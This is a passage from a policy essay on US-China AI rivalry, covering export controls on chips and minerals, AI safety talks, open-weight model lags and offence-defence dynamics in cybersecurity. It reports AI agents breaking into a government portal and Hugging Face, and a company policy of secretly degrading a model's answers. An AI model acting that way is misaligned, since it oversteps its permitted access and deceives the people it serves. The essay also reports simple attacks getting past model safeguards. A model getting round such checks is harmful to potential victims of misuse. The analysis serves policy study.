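Some of these figures are rough. The 8,100 for packaging is just 90², because Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers whose individual shares are unknown. The omission hardly matters, because even a single company with the other 10 per cent would add only 100.

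Some rows compare companies and others compare countries, which matters more. The index for producing frontier models is about 500 by developer but 5,500 by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The figure for memory would rise from about 4,200 to roughly 6,600 if the two South Korean companies counted as one supplier. Governments impose embargoes, so the country figures are a better guide to how much damage an embargo could do.

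US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), support the mineral shares. They put China's share of primary low-purity gallium at 99 per cent and of natural graphite at about 80 per cent. The check is only partly independent, because Akimitsu took the gallium figure from the same agency. The shares for refining and chips come mostly from industry bodies and market researchers, and the figure for model use comes from a single platform in July 2026. China's share of mined antimony, another metal it has used as leverage, is only 36 per cent.

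### How long a chokepoint lasts

Vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense depends on how long a buyer would need to find a substitute, which a high index doesn't show. Akimitsu's figures suggest that the United States could eventually replace much of what it gets from China, because the ore is spread more widely than the refineries. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the graphite. It has 1.3 per cent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refineries that handle about a third of the world's alumina recover almost none of the gallium in it.

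Private companies are unlikely to fill the gap on their own. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a new refinery would face the same competition. A new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production.

In the meantime, losing access to a mineral would do far more damage than paying more for it. If a mineral makes up a small share *θ* of a product's cost, a given percentage rise in its price raises the product's cost by only *θ* times that percentage. Suppose gallium accounts for 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip. Tripling its price would add about 0.2 per cent to the cost of the chip, but a manufacturer with no gallium couldn't make the chip at all.

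Gallium is cheap to stockpile. The world produced about 909 tonnes in 2025, which would cost roughly $900 million at an illustrative price of $1,000 a kilogram. Gallium also keeps its value in storage better than AI chips, which soon fall behind newer ones. A long truce could therefore weaken China's leverage more than America's, provided China exported enough gallium for buyers to stockpile it.

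### Weaponized interdependence

Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub gains power over those who depend on it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this power "weaponized interdependence". The government can deny rivals access to the hub, which they called the chokepoint effect, or gather information from whatever passes through it, the panopticon effect. SWIFT, the Belgian system that banks use to send payment instructions, has been used in both ways. American officials searched its records for terrorist funding after 2001, and SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks in 2012.

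The American chip rule of November 2026 could have both effects. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule's main aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier laboratory uses.

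If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department expects companies to keep records of these checks, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The rule therefore blocks access and also creates records that could help American officials follow Chinese AI development.

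That information could be useful for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can often hold back only if each soon notices when the other speeds up. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that computing power is easier to govern than other inputs because it can be detected and counted and comes from few suppliers. But denying access tends to remove this source of information. If a Chinese laboratory switches to chips from a Chinese factory, American suppliers no longer have records of what it buys.

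### From the first chip controls to the latest truce

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell within the limits, and a year later the US government tightened the limits. China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023.

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) dates most of China's later moves. The table sets them beside the American controls and the meetings between President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping:

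| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The United States widens its chip controls, and China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | After new American tariffs, China imposes controls on seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | China broadens its rare-earth controls, and Trump and Xi then reach a truce in Busan, South Korea |
| November 2025 | China suspends the December 2024 ban and the October controls for a year |
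| May 2026 | The two governments agree at a summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | At a summit in Washington, they agree to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States announces its rule on foreign data centres |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation on AI |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027 |
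| 30 November 2026 | China restricts exports of some advanced robots, and the United States warns companies about the risks of doing business in China |

The truce expires on 10 January 2027. While the minerals ban is suspended, exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to American military users.

Chip sales to China were also uncertain in 2026. The United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is not its most advanced chip, to certain Chinese customers under licence. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed products from that generation to China, according to *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese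 chipmakers also suspended some shipments after the new American rule.

### Bargaining over trade

If both sides hold chokepoints, each should be able to extract concessions from the other, and the record broadly supports this. The United States tightened its controls repeatedly until the end of 2024, and Project Ploughshares observed that China's mineral restrictions had barely changed American imports. China's rare-earth controls of 2025 had much more effect. In July 2025, after China agreed to release more rare earths, the United States lifted the restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. The Straits Times reports that China's controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war.

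The change of president in January 2025 weakens this comparison, because Trump might have been more willing than Biden to trade export controls for other concessions, regardless of what China did.

The events of November 2026 suggest that dependence restrained China's retaliation more than it restrained the American rule that prompted it. The United States announced its data-centre rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, despite its dependence on Chinese minerals. China threatened countermeasures, but eight days after the announcement it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". She advised against bringing back the rare-earth controls, which would have ended the truce.

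The bargaining also left important problems unsolved. Almost a year after the Busan truce, the two sides were still working on American concerns about rare earth shortages, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report on the September summit.

Short truces may do little to reassure either side that trade will last. Suppose that each two-month extension has a 95 per cent chance of renewal. The chance that the truce lapses at some point in a year is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. That exceeds the 20 per cent threshold for starting a race in the earlier example based on Copeland's theory. A single one-year extension with the same chance of renewal would keep the risk at 5 per cent.

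### Efforts to depend less on each other

Critics of interdependence predict that each side will try to escape it, and both have tried. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese company SMIC made without ASML's most advanced machines. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a third national fund for its chip industry, with about 344 billion yuan ($48 billion).

That chip was an achievement, but making a phone processor doesn't show that a factory can produce AI chips cheaply or in large numbers. In 2024 Project Ploughshares judged China to be two generations behind in chip technology. Two years later, China's objections to the data-centre rule suggested that Chinese companies still needed foreign computing power. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry accusing the United States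 of disrupting global supply chains.

This drive for self-sufficiency began before the American controls. China founded its first national chip fund in 2014 and made domestic chip production a goal of its industrial policy the next year. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, but it is hard to say how much of the later progress they caused.

The United States has moved to reduce its own dependence. In July 2025, three months after China restricted seven rare earths, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs an American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its products. The guarantee keeps Chinese competitors from ruining the company simply by selling more cheaply, which is how European producers were driven out of the gallium business.

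Diversification had achieved little by 2025. Akimitsu finds that the concentration index rose from 3,768 in 2020 to 5,054 in 2025 for rare-earth mining and from 9,401 to 9,804 for gallium production. It fell from 7,134 to 6,242 for tungsten mining. These figures can't show whether projects that began in 2025 will succeed, because few could have produced anything yet.

A country that controls a supply chokepoint also has a reason to keep its customers from switching to other suppliers. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports an American claim that China is trying to prevent companies from diversifying their supplies. The Chinese government replied that its laws are defensive and don't target particular countries.

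Complete self-sufficiency is probably out of reach for both countries. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) notes that components make up about two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods, and that many are so specialised that only a few companies make them. The essay advises governments to find their weak points and secure alternatives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in November 2026 that the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

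Partial self-sufficiency in the AI supply chain could leave each country with less to lose by racing, even if the two continue to trade heavily in everything else.

### Talks about AI itself

The United States and China have held talks on AI safety while bargaining over chips and minerals. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials' view that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Each side might therefore learn something useful for competition as well as for safety.

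At the September summit, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The American side calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but left open what counts as an incident and who would answer a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo points out that each country would first need a system for making its own companies report serious incidents, because otherwise its government might have nothing to pass on.

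Such a channel could prevent an accident from starting a conflict. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warns that if something similar happened between the United States and China, neither would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't under attack. A channel would help even if both countries kept developing AI at full speed.

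It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, so the two governments may count the summit itself as that exchange. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control but made no specific promise about military decisions.

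None of the announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or how much computing power it uses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both views fit Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be more cautious when its lead is large.

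### Has dependence slowed AI development?

So far, neither country shows signs of holding back because of its dependence on the other. Akimitsu's data include 30 frontier models released worldwide in 2022, 121 in 2023, 168 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 2025 models and American ones 68. Most of the growth came after the first American chip controls, though a count of models doesn't measure their quality, and the levelling off in 2025 could have many causes.

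Investment plans also grew. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A month later the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Companies don't always spend what they announce, but these plans don't suggest that fear of a break in trade made them cautious. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028.

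Chip controls have probably slowed some Chinese projects. Project Ploughshares says that China's reliance on Western hardware delayed its progress in certain areas. But a chip shortage slows a laboratory whether or not its government wants to preserve good relations, so this kind of delay is different from a government deciding to hold back when it has the chips.

Slowing only one competitor can still improve safety, because a longer lead gives the leader more time for precautions. If chip controls work this way, they reduce danger by making the race less equal, not by making the rivals depend on each other. But in practice, nothing obliges the leader to use the extra time for precautions. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The benefit could also be temporary if the controls help China build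 a chip industry that the United States can't restrict.

Nobody can measure how fast AI would have developed if the two countries hadn't depended on each other, so the growth we observe can't tell us whether dependence slowed the race or sped it up. Suppose AI investment in both countries grew by 50 per cent in a year. If it would otherwise have grown by 70 per cent, dependence slowed the race, but if it would have grown by only 30 per cent, the effort to become self-sufficient sped the race up.

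Comparing the progress of Chinese laboratories that stockpiled American chips with that of laboratories that didn't would help to show how much the shortage mattered. It wouldn't show whether fear of losing trade restrains the Chinese government, because all of these laboratories have the same government. Testing this statistically would require several pairs of rivals at the frontier of AI with different degrees of dependence, and the United States and China are the only such pair. The best evidence may eventually come from government archives, if they show that officials in either country rejected or delayed an AI project because they feared losing the other's chips or minerals.

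## Evidence from the spread of AI models

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access over the internet. A government can stop a shipment of chips at the border, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Each open release lets more people use a capability without anyone's permission, so these releases are the most direct evidence of the effects of decentralisation.

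### How long the leaders stay ahead

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the estimate rose to six months.

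*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, so any single figure depends on when it is measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

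Other estimates vary more, and some come from organisations with an interest in the result. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put a Chinese model about eight months behind. The article adds that the centre probably has its own political agenda.

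| Source | Open-weight model | Lag in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | the best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | trend across several models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train their models for public tests but not for private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a poorly configured copy would make the gap look too large.

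Most of the figures don't support one technology executive's claim, in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that the gap was collapsing exponentially and would soon disappear. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months for 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than the gap in early 2026. Raschka measured lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend. However, Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But some developers train their models partly on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation, which makes it easier to catch up with a leader than to overtake one.

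People also can't use a model they download unless they have the hardware to run it. According to Tom's Hardware, the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested configuration uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people would have to rent the largest models from a hosting company, which could refuse a suspicious customer. Individuals do catch up later, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within about a year.

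### The lag in hacking ability

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of a dangerous capability spreading, because the same skill helps people find flaws whether they want to repair them or exploit them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

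The range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on this test. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't among the best at hacking, so its lag there was longer than the published range suggests. AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. They also include no defenders.

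In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. The gap may have widened after two closed models made unusually large advances in April, or Epoch AI's index may measure the gap differently from AISI's tests.

### The case for letting capability spread

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that society should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things. His examples include secure software and cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of disease. People who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful guardian, who might turn on them.

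In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that decentralised defence might not be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. He suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, and the bodies could only approve all of the chips or none. So even an advocate of decentralised defence wanted the most dangerous input to require joint consent, which is distributed power in the strict sense.

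In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding who may work on the most capable models. He points to an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to secretly degrade its model's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety depends on finding and correcting mistakes, as in medicine and aviation, so more researchers should be able to look for them.

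Outside tests can reveal when a developer overstates a model's abilities. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the leading American models of the time, but The Decoder reports that CAISI's private tests placed it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Researchers can run tests like these on closed models too, although some safety research needs the parameters themselves, including, AISI says, part of its own work. A developer could give researchers access to the parameters without letting everyone else download them.

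Konwinski proposes a "research commons", in which universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power and state-of-the-art models. He doesn't call for openness at all costs. The commons would still have to decide whom to admit and what to publish, though it might make those decisions more fairly than a company would.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a criminal group can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

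### What a release gives up

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair a weak safeguard, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, it permanently loses these options. AISI notes that people can often undo even the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but never past those of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the study and chose the tests, but government testers had reached similar conclusions about the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI said that safeguards barely hindered its work. CAISI found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than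 the American models it was compared with.

These tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, not how much harm open models have caused. That harm is hard to measure because investigators can rarely tell which model, if any, an attacker used. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 makes hacking cheaper. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models. The added danger depends on how many people wanted to carry out attacks but lacked the skill.

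For biology, the best evidence on that question is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It compared novices who could use AI models for laboratory work with novices who had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group (four people) and 7 per cent of the second (five people) completed the main set of tasks. That difference could easily be due to chance, and with only 153 participants, the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. These results suggest that hands-on skill was still a serious barrier for novices in 2025, but anyone can now download a more capable model than those in the trial.

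### Attack and defence as both sides improve

People who disagree about open release often disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Ben Garfinkel (not the economist behind the trade models) and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the answer can change as both sides gain resources. In their models of land invasion and cyberattack, growth in both sides' resources favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they called "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

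An invented example shows why this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. The defender repairs what it finds. The attacker can then use the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which on average number

100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If *x* is 10 per cent, the attacker has nine usable flaws. If better tools raise *x* to 50 per cent for both sides, the attacker has 25, but at 90 per cent it has nine again. Spreading the same tool to everyone can therefore increase the number of usable flaws before reducing it.

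Giving the defender better tools before the attacker gets them removes most of the dangerous period. If the defender can find 50 per cent of 100 flaws while the attacker can find only 10 per cent, the attacker can use only five. When the attacker reaches 50 per cent and the defender has reached 90, the number is still five. Using similar models with the same blind spots also helps the defender, because the attacker will then mostly find flaws that the defender has already repaired.

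The calculation assumes that a fix protects everyone immediately. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so a defender that finds flaws quickly but delivers updates slowly could leave its users worse off for a time.

Biological defence is slower still, because the human immune system can't be updated remotely like software, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for software therefore gives little reassurance about engineered pathogens.

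### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argued that the first model with a dangerous ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it soon falls, so efforts to stop the spread will eventually fail. Before the ability spreads, society has an "adaptation buffer" in which it can see the ability coming, and Toner proposed using this time to prepare.

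Anthropic tried something close to this in 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, explains that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and set up Project Glasswing to use it for defence. Fasano and colleagues say the project's trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

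Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues describe it as having strong abilities of the same kind. They don't claim it equals Mythos Preview, and Barry's estimate might imply that it was still somewhat behind. Even so, defenders had only about five months before anyone could download a model with these abilities. To repair 10,000 flaws in that time, developers would have to fix about 67 a day, and users would then have to install the updates. A large software company might manage its share, but an organisation that depends on old equipment probably couldn't.

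Defenders also lose time while a laboratory keeps its progress secret. If a company finishes a model in January and tells nobody until April, rivals may already be three months into matching it when defenders start work. Toner's approach therefore depends on laboratories disclosing capabilities early, though they need not release the models early.

### Restricted release as a test of concentrated access

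Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders an advantage, but it couldn't stop another company from releasing a similar model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. As in the unilateralist's curse, the developer most willing to publish can decide for the rest whether a capability is released. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June. By July, CAISI had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed it, and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

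OpenAI took a similar approach to Anthropic's. In September 2026 it said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced defensive tools too. They also quote a view that the delay showed Chinese developers managing risk in a more sophisticated way. But critics told them that safeguards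 are harder to enforce after a release, and two weeks is very little time to repair software.

Permanent restriction also creates a new kind of dependence. In June 2026 the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the shutdown raised doubts about relying on American AI and gave Chinese competitors an opportunity. Customers who had never worried about who controlled their model now had a reason to prefer one that no government could switch off. Critics of interdependence would predict the same reaction to an embargo on chips or minerals.

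Official oversight falls mostly on the models that are easiest to withdraw. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. If that continues, a company could avoid review by releasing its model openly, and it would then be unable to correct a mistake later.

Nobody knows how many attacks restricted release has prevented. A fair test would compare flaws that defenders learned about before an open model could find them with similar flaws that defenders didn't learn about in time. Anthropic's count of flaws shows that defenders were active, but not how many flaws attackers would otherwise have used.

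### Whether open releases speed up rivals

Open releases could plausibly speed up the race or slow it down. A company that sees a free model four months behind its own may hurry to stay ahead, or it may decide that a lead is worth less than it thought because customers will soon have a free alternative. Gan's result that full publication would end the race doesn't settle the question, because actual releases are far more limited.

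The evidence for the first effect is mostly statements. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Axios reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had just made its cyber model more permissive, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2. That release may not have caused the change, since OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic's restricted models.

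The evidence that open models reduce the rewards of leading the race is just as weak. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were open-weight in August 2026. But closed models accounted for 96 per cent of revenue there between May and September 2025. These figures cover different periods and only one marketplace, so they can't show how profits changed. They suggest that open models can be widely used without yet taking much of the money that the leading laboratories compete for.

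The lag also affects how long a leader could pause without losing its lead. If its rivals are four months behind and keep their present speed, they would overtake it during a six-month pause. But if they depend on distillation from the leader's models, they would also slow down once they had no new models to learn from. Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress depends on the leaders, so a short lag is weak evidence that pausing would be futile.

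### Training across scattered computers

An open release lets more people use a model, but training one from scratch still takes a large data centre. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, which is far too slow over the internet. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In the researchers' experiments, this reduced communication by a factor of 500.

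In late 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 chips across three continents. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text in the training data. INTELLECT-1 learned from about a trillion fragments, so it needed about 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took nearly 100 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Its speculative estimate for xAI's closed model Grok 4 is about 8,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Newer projects using scattered chips may have come closer, though frontier training runs have grown too.

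If developers could train frontier models across scattered sites, this would undermine any agreement that relies on inspectors finding large data centres. For now, downloading a capable model and modifying it is far easier. That can take as little as one server, so those inspectors would already miss it.
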